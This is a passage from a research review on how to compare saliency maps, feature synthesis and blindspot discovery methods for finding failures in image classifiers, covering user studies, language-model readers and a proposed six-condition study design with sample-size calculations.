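Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark that covers both saliency maps and feature synthesis, a very different kind of explanation. They retrained an ImageNet classifier on slightly altered data so that each of 12 triggers led to a particular wrong label. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were everyday objects. For example, a smiling emoji caused the model to label an image "bullfrog", and a fork caused it to label one "cicada".

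The team tested 16 saliency methods on 100 images with pasted triggers, using two networks. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. As a baseline, they scored an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the classifier. Many methods did no better than the edge detector. Five did somewhat better on average, and only Occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion may have had an advantage because it suits features of moderate size, though it has known difficulties with very small and very large ones.

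Pixel correlation can underrate a map that would help a person. The triggers measured 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, so they covered about 8% of it. Suppose a map marks only a tenth of the trigger, perhaps the emoji's eyes and mouth, and nothing else in the picture. With $a = 0.1$ for the share of the trigger it marks and $p = 0.082$ for the share of the image that the trigger covers, its correlation with the mask is

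$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-p)}{1 - a\,p}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.918}{0.992}} \approx 0.30.$$

That is a low score for a map that would lead a reader straight to the emoji.

The other explanations in the benchmark came from feature synthesis. These methods construct new images or patches that push the model towards a chosen answer, in the hope that they will resemble the trigger. They don't require any images that contain it. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. They showed people ten synthesised pictures for a trigger and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000. (The team also had CLIP answer the questions, but people did better.)

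Guessing would give 12.5% correct answers. None of the nine methods averaged 50% or more, and none was generally successful with the visual styles. The best individual methods were the team's two, the earlier method they were based on, and one that creates an image to increase the model's output for the chosen class. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, though not by a significant margin.

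Even these modest scores probably overstate how well the methods would find unknown faults. The eight options included the right answer, and a fork in a distorted picture is easier to recognise when "fork" is on the list. The methods were also given the target class, whereas a developer who didn't know that "cicada" was affected might have to inspect pictures for all 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues add that models learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

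They conclude that feature synthesis achieves more with less data, because the saliency methods often failed even on images that contained the trigger. But although they tested both kinds of explanation on the same planted triggers, they scored saliency maps by pixel correlation and synthesised pictures by how often people answered correctly. These scores can't be compared directly, since a correlation of 0.3 is neither better nor worse than 40% correct answers.

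Pixel scores also predict human results poorly. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) took three automatic scores of how well a map covers the labelled object and compared them with how accurately people judged the model's answers. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Colin and colleagues scored maps by how far the model's confidence falls when the most highlighted pixels are removed, and found that some of the best-scoring maps were among the least useful to people.

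If Casper and colleagues had shown people the saliency maps and asked the same eight-option questions, the results would have been hard to interpret, because people could have noticed an emoji in each of several photographs labelled "bullfrog" with little help from a heatmap.

### Maps against plain examples

Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a saliency map can only help a developer study features in images the developer already has, because the map requires an image. A developer who has those images can also check which ones the model gets wrong, and they argue that this may work just as well or better for finding failures.

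Nguyen and colleagues had tested part of this argument with 320 members of the public. For each image, participants saw the classifier's answer and confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A third of the images were ordinary ones that the classifier got right, a third were ordinary ones that it got wrong, and a third were images whose pixels the researchers had slightly altered to cause an error.

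| What people saw in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. The heatmap that ignores the classifier, made by a program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture, was about as useful as the two real saliency maps. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, heatmaps improved accuracy by up to 4 points over confidence scores alone. They may have helped by drawing attention to the object, which requires no information about the model.

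Neither maps nor similar images helped with dog breeds in this mixture of images. People did significantly worse with similar images and with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the model's answer. People without specialist knowledge couldn't tell the breeds apart even with similar images to compare. On unaltered photographs of dogs, however, similar images gave the best results. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

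The study shows that a comparison needs a condition with plain examples. If people formed more correct hypotheses with saliency maps than with no information, the reason might be the photographs underneath the heatmaps. Participants should therefore see the same photographs and predictions with and without the maps. The study doesn't show that groups of images are better than maps for finding blindspots, because its participants judged single predictions.

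Casper and colleagues' argument is weakest when a signal appears in every image of a class. Suppose every pre-puberty X-ray in the test set carries the hospital tag, and no other X-ray does. A model that relies on the tag will make very few errors, so neither a developer who examines those errors nor a discovery method will find the problem. The failures will appear only when another hospital tags its images differently, but a saliency map can mark the tag before then.

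The false alarms take away much of this advantage, since maps often mark the tag whether or not the model uses it. A map can still be a useful source of suspicions, but the developer would have to test them by adding the tag to other X-rays, as Adebayo and colleagues did to calculate their spurious score. Another reply is that the maps contain information that people overlook, in which case a better reader would learn more from them.

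Concept explanations face the same challenge. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used synthetic images of abstract figures, whose biases the researchers fully controlled, and asked people which attributes mattered to the model. This task is unusually close to writing a hypothesis. People had trouble interpreting automatically discovered concepts and could not identify the relevant attributes. According to Colin and colleagues, people given these concepts or altered versions of the images did not answer better than people given no explanation.

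### User studies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run many user studies of saliency maps, but they mostly ask participants about the maps themselves. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared Grad-CAM maps from a standard classifier with maps from one trained to ignore irrelevant parts of the image, and preferred the latter 70.7% of the time. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people which of four heatmaps gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

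People's preference for a saliency map, and their trust in the model after seeing it, can be misleading measures of how well the map reveals faults. If a model recognises wolves by the snow, the most useful map covers the snow and leaves out the wolf. People might well call this map unclear and, rightly, trust the model less. A map that neatly outlined the wolf would get better ratings but hide the fault.

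*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps of photographs that contained at least two kinds of object and asked which one the model was focusing on, a question with a right answer. This tests whether people can read a heatmap correctly, which they must be able to do before they can infer anything from it. Whether they can infer where the model fails from what it focuses on remains untested.

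*DEXTER* (2025) comes closer to that inference. Its software generates images that strongly activate a classifier and then writes a report on the classifier's biases. The team trained classifiers to estimate a person's age group, some with a gender bias and some without, and asked 100 crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. Because the team had planted the bias, they could compare the ratings with the truth. But participants knew from the question what kind of problem to look for, and they did not have to find it themselves because the software had already described it in the report.

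## Whether a model can replace the human reader

Reading is the slowest and most expensive part of the protocol. Johnson and colleagues needed 15 trained participants to describe 60 groups of images, and Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people to compare nine ways of synthesising images. A model could read the same material in minutes, which would let researchers test many more classifiers. Researchers have tried three kinds of model: a classifier trained for the purpose, the image-text network CLIP, and language models. Only the language models produce a written hypothesis.

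### A classifier trained to read explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, were replying to Adebayo and colleagues, who had found that explanations often fail to reveal a spurious signal the user doesn't know about. They asked whether explanations contain the information at all, even if people miss it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train 100 networks on images in which one class carries a spurious signal, such as a small square in the corner, and 100 networks that do not rely on it. Each network starts from different random weights.
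2. Set aside 30 networks of each kind.
3. Run an explanation method on the other 140, and train a second classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network produced it.
4. Test this classifier on explanations of new images from the 60 networks it has never seen.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, which suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the signal. The score has the same unit for heatmaps and lists of training images, so researchers can compare the two directly.

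The idea comes from information theory. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of explanations from networks that rely on the signal, $P_0$ the distribution from networks that don't, $Y$ the kind of network, and $f(x)$ the classifier's estimate after seeing explanation $x$. With equal numbers of both kinds, the classifier's average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_0, P_1) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(Y|x \,\|\, f(x))\big].$$

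$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The last term is the penalty for the classifier's own imperfections. If it were zero, we could calculate the divergence exactly from the loss. For example, suppose the heatmaps differ only in how often the corner lights up, which is 80% of the time for faulty networks and 20% for sound ones. The divergence is then 0.28 bits, the lowest possible loss is 0.72, and the best possible accuracy is 80%. In practice, the last term is rarely zero and the loss has no upper limit, so Cardozo and colleagues report the accuracy instead.

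The study tested three signals on two sets of simple images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solid shapes). The signals were heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, influential examples (the training images that most affected a prediction), and concepts (features that another program extracted from the network's activations).

| Images and signal | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
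|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The 95% intervals extend at most 0.04 in either direction, so every explanation contained some information about the signal. But the ranking depends on the dataset, with influential examples first on dSprites and heatmaps first by a wide margin on 3dshapes.

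The team also showed that the score is low for a useless explanation. They made artificial heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.51. On the known-signal measure from Adebayo and colleagues, the same noise scored 0.97, barely below the 1.00 for ideal heatmaps that marked exactly what each network used.

The ideal heatmaps scored only 0.82 because the classifier has to guess on images that lack the signal and come from classes unconnected with it. A faulty network has nothing unusual to highlight in these images, so the ideal maps look the same for both kinds of network. On these images in 3dshapes, however, the classifier identified the kind of network from real heatmaps 98% to 100% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person might use. Training on the signal had presumably changed the networks in a way that left faint traces even in these maps.

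A high score therefore doesn't show that an explanation would help a developer. The classifier also had an advantage over a developer, having learned from 140 networks whose fault, or lack of one, was known. A harder test would train it on networks that rely on the square and test it on networks that rely on the stripe. Even then, the classifier would only label each network "faulty" or "sound", without describing the images on which the network fails. The score is most useful for ruling methods out, because if a well-trained classifier can't detect a fault from an explanation, a person probably can't either.

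### Extending the score to groups of images

Cardozo and colleagues did not test blindspot discovery methods, but their score could in principle apply to them. Researchers could run a discovery method on all 200 networks with the same test images, then train a classifier to identify the kind of network from a group of 20 images the method returned. For a fair comparison, the classifier for saliency maps should also receive 20 maps at a time.

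The test images would have to include the signal on classes it doesn't predict. Otherwise the signal would cause few errors, and the groups would not reflect it. The classifier should not see which images the network got wrong, because it could then learn to count errors and ignore what the images have in common. The test would also need a baseline score from randomly chosen errors. A faulty network makes many of its errors on images with the signal, so even a few random errors would probably reveal the fault.

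The proposal would also have much less data, because a network yields a heatmap for every image but only a few groups, and groups from the same network are not independent. With one decision for each of the 60 held-out networks, an accuracy of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.90. That interval is too wide to distinguish heatmaps from influential examples on dSprites, so the proposal would need several hundred more networks.

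### CLIP as a judge

Casper and colleagues tried to automate their survey, in which people looked at synthesised pictures and picked the planted trigger from eight options. They used CLIP to compute the similarity between a picture and each option, then converted the similarities into confidences that add up to 1. CLIP compared the picture with images when the triggers were pasted pictures or visual styles, and with words when they were everyday objects such as a fork.

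People did better than CLIP and were more consistent. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, however. The human score is the share of 100 people who chose correctly, while CLIP's is its confidence in the right answer. If CLIP gave the right option 0.3 and each of the other seven 0.1, it would have picked correctly but scored only 0.3. People also saw all ten pictures for a trigger together, so they could notice what the distorted pictures had in common. CLIP judged them one at a time, and for most methods the team averaged the results. The experiment dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about newer models that can consider several images at once. CLIP could not have done the protocol's task anyway, because it can only choose from a list.

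### Language models as study participants

Several teams have used language models in place of human readers. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a user study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models as the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but their agreement with people varied by model and by settings such as whether the model remembered earlier questions. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as the readers of concept explanations. It relies on the study by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues for evidence that the models' conclusions tend to match people's, so the two papers do not provide independent support.

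In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) propose measures that researchers can apply to both people and multimodal language models. They expect the models to complement user testing, not replace it.

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 multimodal models as judges on more than 1,800 examples in which they had altered the question, the image or the answer. Many of the models neglected evidence in the image or the text, and irrelevant changes affected their verdicts. A reader model with this weakness might ignore a heatmap and write the same hypothesis whatever it showed.

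### Hypotheses written by a model

Several discovery methods already attach machine-written descriptions to their groups. The checks on these descriptions vary widely, and few come close to testing a claim on new images.

HiBug2 describes each group of images with a combination of tags assigned by GPT. Chen and colleagues had software verify that each tag came from the permitted list and had GPT review its own attributes. They report few problems but don't give a measured error rate for the tags. They argue that a few wrong tags would rarely change a group's average accuracy, which is reasonable if the mistakes are random. But GPT and the classifier may make mistakes on the same images. Suppose GPT tags ten images "dim light", but six are dim and four are only blurred. If the classifier gets the six right and misses the four, its accuracy on the group is 60%, and the errors will be attributed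 to dim light when the problem is blur.

Small groups can also have low accuracy by chance. Chen and colleagues counted a group as a failure if accuracy on it was at least 20 points lower than overall, and allowed groups as small as ten images. If a classifier is 78% accurate on every kind of image, about one in 20 ten-image groups will still count as a failure. HiBug2 returned 1,086 failing groups for one classifier on images of five kinds of bear, with 850 images of each. Some of those groups probably failed by chance, even if their descriptions are accurate.

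Zhang and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write hypotheses for GH-ESD, some from general knowledge and some from captions of the images. After the trend test, 102 remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each was related to any of the benchmark's 21 known detection failures. It matched 74% of the hypotheses to a failure and found a match for 90% of the failures. About 75 hypotheses therefore shared about 19 failures, so the model must have accepted many near-duplicates or loosely related descriptions. It may also have favoured its own way of describing things, since it had written the hypotheses.

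CB-SLICE takes its words from the classifier's own concept predictions. For each group, it changes one predicted concept at a time, calculates how much this alters an image's membership of the group, and uses the concepts with the largest effect as the description. Konforti and colleagues argue that a separate language or image-text model may also bring its own biases into a description. For one group of women the classifier misclassified as men, a keyword method called Bias-to-Text produced "native" and Domino produced "man".

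The concept predictions can also help show why a label is wrong. If the classifier predicted a concept wrongly, the error began with recognising that concept. If all the concepts are right and the label is still wrong, the combination may have been rare in training, as with blond men. These are advantages, but Konforti and colleagues compared the descriptions only through selected examples and did not measure how often the descriptions were correct or whether people understood them better.

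Liu and colleagues planted failures in chest X-ray classifiers so they could compare the words that the method picked out of the reports and metadata with a known cause. They repeated each experiment 100 times with new samples of 1,000 training and 300 test images. The words were consistently related to the planted cause across the runs. Without any grouping, the same analysis of the noisy-label failure produced only the uninformative word "normal".

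Two features of the design made success easier. Each run produced up to five groups, and the team reported the one that overlapped most with the planted failure. A hospital could not make that choice without already knowing the failure. In the experiment where the word "lateral" emerged, the metadata already recorded the angle of the X-ray, so the method only had to pick the right word from it.

### Agents that run their own tests

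An agent also chooses what to look at and then tests its ideas. SAIA, an agent built by Li and colleagues, runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can query the classifier, retrieve the images with the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones. When it reaches a conclusion, it checks the claim on 20 generated images and starts again if the result is poor. It may take ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

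To evaluate SAIA, the team built 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance. Each model combines a network that detects an object with another that checks for an attribute, and lowers the score if the attribute is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' responses better with each round. They also did better than the best of ten independent runs by an agent without the final check, so the improvement did not come only from more attempts. GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the planted reliance and also preferred SAIA's to the alternatives.

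Li and colleagues then built ten models that each relied on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of five cases when the model needed them together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. This matters for blindspots because a model that accepts either cue does badly only when both are missing, so an agent that has found only one will predict failures that don't happen, as with the tench in the net.

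On existing models, SAIA reported that an object detector for driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the detector responded, not how many pedestrians it missed, so their result raises the serious possibility that it misses people who cross elsewhere but does not establish it. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes another automated search for unexpected associations, this time in vision-language models. The search uses captions and a language model to propose features, then scores them by how well they predict which images a model retrieves. These scores are also evidence of reliance, not of a performance gap.

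An agent like SAIA replaces the discovery tool as well as the reader. If researchers gave it a heatmap and also let it run experiments, it might reach a correct answer without using the heatmap. To compare tools, they would have to give it only each tool's output.

Letting a model design its own experiments doesn't always help, either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that did so performed about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results. The task was to explain the parts of language models, not image classifiers.

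### What a reader model already knows

Even a model that sees only the output may get the answer from somewhere else. Chen and colleagues asked GPT to guess where classifiers would fail, given a list of attributes but no information about the model under test. Performance on the groups it named was 18.4% lower than overall for image classification, 27.2% lower for estimating people's poses and 18.0% lower for object detection. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, hypotheses written from general knowledge alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those written from the image captions and 0.73 for both together. (The trend test still used the detectors' errors to choose among them.)

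Such guesses succeed because different models often fail in the same places. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the groups for each of four object detectors and found an average overlap of 86%. A reader who knows that detectors miss half-hidden objects will often be right without looking at anything. For three image classifiers, the overlap was only 31%, which leaves more for a tool to reveal.

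A language model's prior knowledge is a disadvantage when a classifier behaves in an unusual way. Some of SAIA's test models had unlikely biases, such as a suit detector that responded more strongly to suits worn by women. SAIA described these models less accurately, and Li and colleagues think the language model's prior knowledge is the likely reason. A comparison that used only familiar failures would not reveal this weakness.

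A model may also have memorized the answer in training. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could list the published components of one circuit they had asked it to explain, along with their functions. The problem was easy to overlook because the agent's analysis did not mention this, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and contained mistakes in its reconstruction of the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorized the same circuit. Waterbirds carries a similar risk, because many papers describe its two planted failures and those descriptions may well be in a reader model's training data.

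Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent therefore used the evidence, although its steady accuracy at lower noise could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret noisy results correctly.

Prior knowledge raises every tool's score and also makes the tools look more alike. Suppose a reader model can guess a correct hypothesis without help in a share $p$ of cases, and in the remaining cases succeeds with probability $t$, which depends on the tool. Its score is

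$$s = p + (1 - p)\,t.$$

With $p = 0.45$, a tool with $t = 0.4$ scores 0.67 and one with $t = 0.2$ scores 0.56. The first tool is twice as informative, but its score is only 11 points higher. Researchers can estimate $p$ by asking the model for hypotheses without giving it any tool output. They could also give it output from a different classifier, which would test whether the model uses the output at all. The second method may underestimate $p$, because if the model does use the output, the mismatched evidence would lead it to replace some correct guesses with wrong ones.

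## Designing and running the full comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested blindspot discovery methods and saliency maps under one protocol. Plumb and colleagues proposed comparing them through written claims but did not do so. Johnson and colleagues tested claims from returned groups and random errors, without saliency maps, and Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations without a discovery method. A research team could build the full comparison mostly from this earlier work but would have to make several new choices.

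### The closest published studies

*AttributionScanner* describes a tool that shows groups and maps together and also uses the maps to form the groups. A late layer of the network gives a list of features $F_{ij}$ for each position in a coarse grid over the image, and Grad-CAM gives each position a weight $W_{ij}$. The tool represents the image by the weighted average

$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, F_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} = 1,$$

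in which highlighted regions count most, and then clusters these averages.

Ten machine learning experts tried the tool on two classifiers. One classifier recognised grey hair with 98.0% accuracy. Some groups of faces had no errors, but their heatmaps highlighted the mouth and eyes instead of the hair. PlaneSpot would rank such a group last, because a group without errors gets a score of zero. The heatmaps may therefore have been early signs of failures that had not happened yet, or they may have been false alarms.

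Eight of the ten experts strongly agreed that the tool helps people validate models. But nobody used the groups or the maps alone, and the team did not test the experts' conclusions on new images. In the other case, the Waterbirds task, the experts already knew that the classifier probably relied on backgrounds. Retraining that classifier with noise added to the groups they had marked raised its accuracy from 85.7% to 89.6%. The team did not repeat this with randomly chosen groups, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' choices.

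*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* also forms groups from maps, and some of its small groups contain a large share of the model's errors. Like *AttributionScanner*, it combines the two kinds of output but does not compare them.

The best example of a control condition comes from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, which tested 240 people on drawings of two abstract animals. The control group saw no explanations, only a grid of 50 images sorted by how confidently the classifier assigned them to one animal or the other. Neither concept explanations nor altered images gave better results than this grid. The study did not include saliency maps.

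### Six conditions

The full comparison needs six conditions, arranged in a grid. Each row uses a different way of choosing 20 images of a class. Within a row, both columns show the same images, one with saliency maps and one without.

| How the study chooses the images | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Plain images | Maps on random images |
| At random from the errors | Random errors | Maps on errors |
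| By a discovery method | Returned groups | Groups and maps together |

Random errors and returned groups come from Johnson and colleagues. The grid as a whole is a new proposal.

Comparing cells within a row isolates the effect of the maps, and comparing cells within a column isolates the effect of the choice of images.

| Contrast | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Maps on random images, against plain images | What maps add when most of the predictions are right |
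| Maps on errors, against random errors | What maps add when the reader sees only failures |
| Groups and maps, against groups | Whether maps help to interpret a group |
| Random errors, against plain images | The value of seeing more of the model's failures |
| Returned groups, against random errors | The value of letting an algorithm select the images |
| Groups and maps, against maps on errors | The value of that selection to someone who already uses maps |

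A developer choosing between the two tools would probably want to compare returned groups with maps on random images. That contrast changes the images and the maps at once, so it can't explain its own result. Suppose readers' claims were correct this often (the numbers are invented):

| Images | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 20% | 30% |
| Random errors | 35% | 40% |
| Returned groups | 60% | 62% |

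Returned groups beat maps on random images by 30 points. A study with only those two conditions would suggest that maps are of little use, although adding maps to random images raised the score by 10 points. A study could also overstate the value of maps by comparing maps on errors with random images without maps. The difference is 20 points, but 15 of those come from showing errors.

The study needs saliency maps for both random images and errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues judged maps of missed objects to be of negligible use, so a study that showed maps only for errors would probably underrate them. Random images alone would include too few errors, because if the model recognises 83% of giraffes, 20 random giraffe photographs will contain only three or four failures.

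The team also has to decide which answer each map explains. Grad-CAM normally keeps only the regions that raise the score for that answer. If a circle makes a SpotCheck model answer "no square", a Grad-CAM map for "square" may leave the circle out, while a map for "no square" could highlight it. Explaining the answer the model gave seems fairer, and readers should know that the map shows this.

If maps help, a follow-up could add a heatmap unrelated to the model, as Colin and colleagues did, to check that attention alone doesn't explain the benefit. The main study should use one type of map and one discovery method, because each extra type of map adds three conditions and each extra discovery method adds two.

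### What must be equal

All six conditions should use the same trained model and the same test set. Readers should also get the same general information about each class, such as the 40 random photographs and the overall accuracy that Johnson and colleagues showed. The other choices are as follows:

| Choice | Setting | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | People who have studied or worked in machine learning | Johnson and colleagues |
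| Images | Four sets of 20 per class, with errors marked | Johnson and colleagues |
| Claims | At most one per set, with blanks allowed and no repeats | New |
| Time | At most five minutes per set | New |
| Hints | None about the fault | The unhinted group of Adebayo and colleagues |
| Assignment | Each reader works with or without maps throughout, and sees all three choices of images, each for a different class | New, based on both studies |

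The discovery method still has an advantage, because it searches the whole test set while a person reading saliency maps sees only 80 images per class. This seems fair, because the algorithm is meant to save people from looking at thousands of images, so the limit should apply to what the person sees. The comparison should also report the algorithm's computing time.

Readers in every condition should describe a kind of image on which they believe the model does worse. Johnson and colleagues instead asked people to describe as many of the 20 images as possible. With random images, that instruction would lead people to write something like "giraffes outdoors", whatever the maps showed. Because the new wording changes the task, the results for returned groups may differ from the published 73% for Domino and 49% for PlaneSpot.

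Participants in the published study took 30 to 55 minutes to describe 12 groups, or roughly 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group, including the instructions. A five-minute limit per group would therefore seldom affect people who see plain photographs. It might be too short for people who see saliency maps, which the team should check in a pilot. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* reports more than ten pilots before the final design.

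Readers should be free to leave a claim blank, because a forced guess provides little evidence about the tool. They should not repeat a claim, because someone who writes "giraffes behind fences" for all four sets could get four correct claims from one idea.

Even an example in the instructions can give participants a hint. Johnson and colleagues explained blindspots using the example of tennis rackets without people. This did no obvious harm in their study, since every condition had the same tutorial. In a test of maps, however, the example could lead participants who see only plain photographs to think about missing objects, an idea the maps are supposed to prompt. Using several kinds of examples, such as poor light, small objects and missing objects, would reduce this risk.

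The instructions in a language model's prompt can also rule out a correct answer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an automated search for spurious signals, in which a language model summarises captions of difficult images. On photographs of celebrities, the model never named gender, because its instructions were to leave out the identity of the object.

Readers will know if they are seeing maps, but the study can hide how it chose the images. Johnson and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had produced every set, including the random errors, and the same statement would work for all six conditions. Each reader stays in one column so that someone who learns from the maps to look at backgrounds doesn't later do the same with plain photographs.

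### Planted and natural failures

The study needs one set of models with blindspots deliberately trained into them, so that the team can count the ones readers missed. It also needs a set with natural failures, because a good result on planted blindspots might not apply to natural ones.

SpotCheck can supply the first collection. If the blindspots were limited to two or three features for the readers' sake, its generator would need different rules for keeping them distinct.

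The animal drawings from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* are an alternative made for human studies, but their published biases are too weak to create a group of images on which the model usually fails. Colour is the stronger of the two biases, and changing an animal's colour changed the classifier's answer for only 7% of images. That is still enough to test whether people notice what a model relies on.

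Before its main experiment, the same study tested the plain grid on 50 people to make sure it did not already reveal both biases. This precaution is useful because if readers in the new study found most planted blindspots from plain images, no tool could show much improvement.

For natural failures, the team could train ordinary classifiers on COCO and choose classes at random from those a classifier recognises at least half the time, as Johnson and colleagues did. Nobody should look at the failures before choosing. Plumb and colleagues took a similar precaution when looking for new blindspots in an ImageNet classifier by asking a colleague to pick the class. The colleague chose "library", and the model was weak on the outsides of libraries and on single bookshelves. The weakness on bookshelves may be a labelling problem, because ImageNet also has a "bookcase" class. The team should check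 for such overlaps before counting a claim as correct.

Different people should read the two collections, because someone who has just found that circles cause errors in drawings may start looking for unexpected objects in photographs.

### What to report

| Measure | Models | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims correct | Both | Clear but false claims look like successes |
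| Discovery rate | Planted | A reader who finds one obvious failure and stops gets a perfect score |
| False discovery rate | Planted | A reader can find every blindspot by guessing widely |
| Size of the gap, with its interval | Both | A gap of 21 points counts the same as one of 60 |
| Reader's estimate of the accuracy | Both | Nobody can see whether a tool makes failures look worse than they are |
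| Agreement between readers | Both | One unusual reader can decide the result |
| Blank and untestable claims | Both | A tool can look accurate because its difficult claims dropped out |
| Time and cost | Both | Extra minutes of work may explain a tool's better results |

For natural failures, the team can replace the false discovery rate with the share of testable claims that turned out to be wrong.

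Scoring a claim about a planted blindspot requires translating its words into features, and *Peel, Don't Whack* shows that the translation rule can change the score. Its strict word-by-word rule gave no credit for "watermarks" or "animals like cows, horses, and goats", because the planted signals had singular names. In six runs on three datasets, the strict rule counted one or two datasets as fully solved, and a lenient rule counted two or three. A comparison of tools should report both scores, as the paper does, and the people who translate the claims should not know which condition produced them.

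Readers' estimates of accuracy matter because the two kinds of tool may mislead them in opposite directions. The groups of images returned by blindspot discovery methods can exaggerate a failure, as in the example of zebras with people. Readers of saliency maps might underestimate it, since people tend to expect too much of classifiers. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants predicted that the classifier would be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. Johnson and colleagues asked readers to estimate accuracy and to say how confident they were in the estimate, and both questions are worth keeping.

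Agreement is difficult to measure from words alone, because annotators often disagree about whether two claims mean the same thing. With SpotCheck, a program can instead collect the images that fit each claim, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, and calculate

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\Phi_1 \cap \Phi_2|}{|\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2|}.$$

If one reader writes "square and circle", another writes "square and blue circle", and half the circles are blue, their agreement is 0.5. Readers can agree closely and still be wrong, because the same images can mislead all of them.

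Cost is easiest to compare per correct claim. Johnson and colleagues paid each participant \$20 for 12 claims, or \$1.67 per claim. A correct claim therefore costs about \$2.30 when 73% of claims are correct and about \$4.80 when 35% are. These figures exclude the cost of computing and of testing the claims.

### How many claims the study needs

A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of producing a significant result if the true difference is as large as expected. To compare two conditions in which shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the claims are correct, at a significance level of 5%, each condition needs about

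$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent claims. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For PlaneSpot's 49% against 35% for random errors, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2499 + 0.2275)}{0.14^2} \approx 190.$$

The size of the difference has a large effect:

| Shares to tell apart | Independent claims per condition |
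|---|---|
| 73% and 35% | 23 |
| 73% and 49% | 61 |
| 49% and 35% | 190 |
| 40% and 35% | 1,470 |

Johnson and colleagues therefore had enough testable claims to detect Domino's large advantage over random errors, but far too few to determine whether PlaneSpot had one.

The last row matters for maps because they may add only a few points. The grid lets the team combine all three rows to estimate the maps' average effect. If maps add five points in every row, about 490 claims per condition are enough. If maps help with random images but do harm with returned groups, the average will hide this, and the team will have to examine each row separately.

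The team should name its main contrasts before it collects data. If it tests six contrasts at the 5% level and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26% (if the tests are independent). Johnson and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and the new study should too.

### Why claims are not independent

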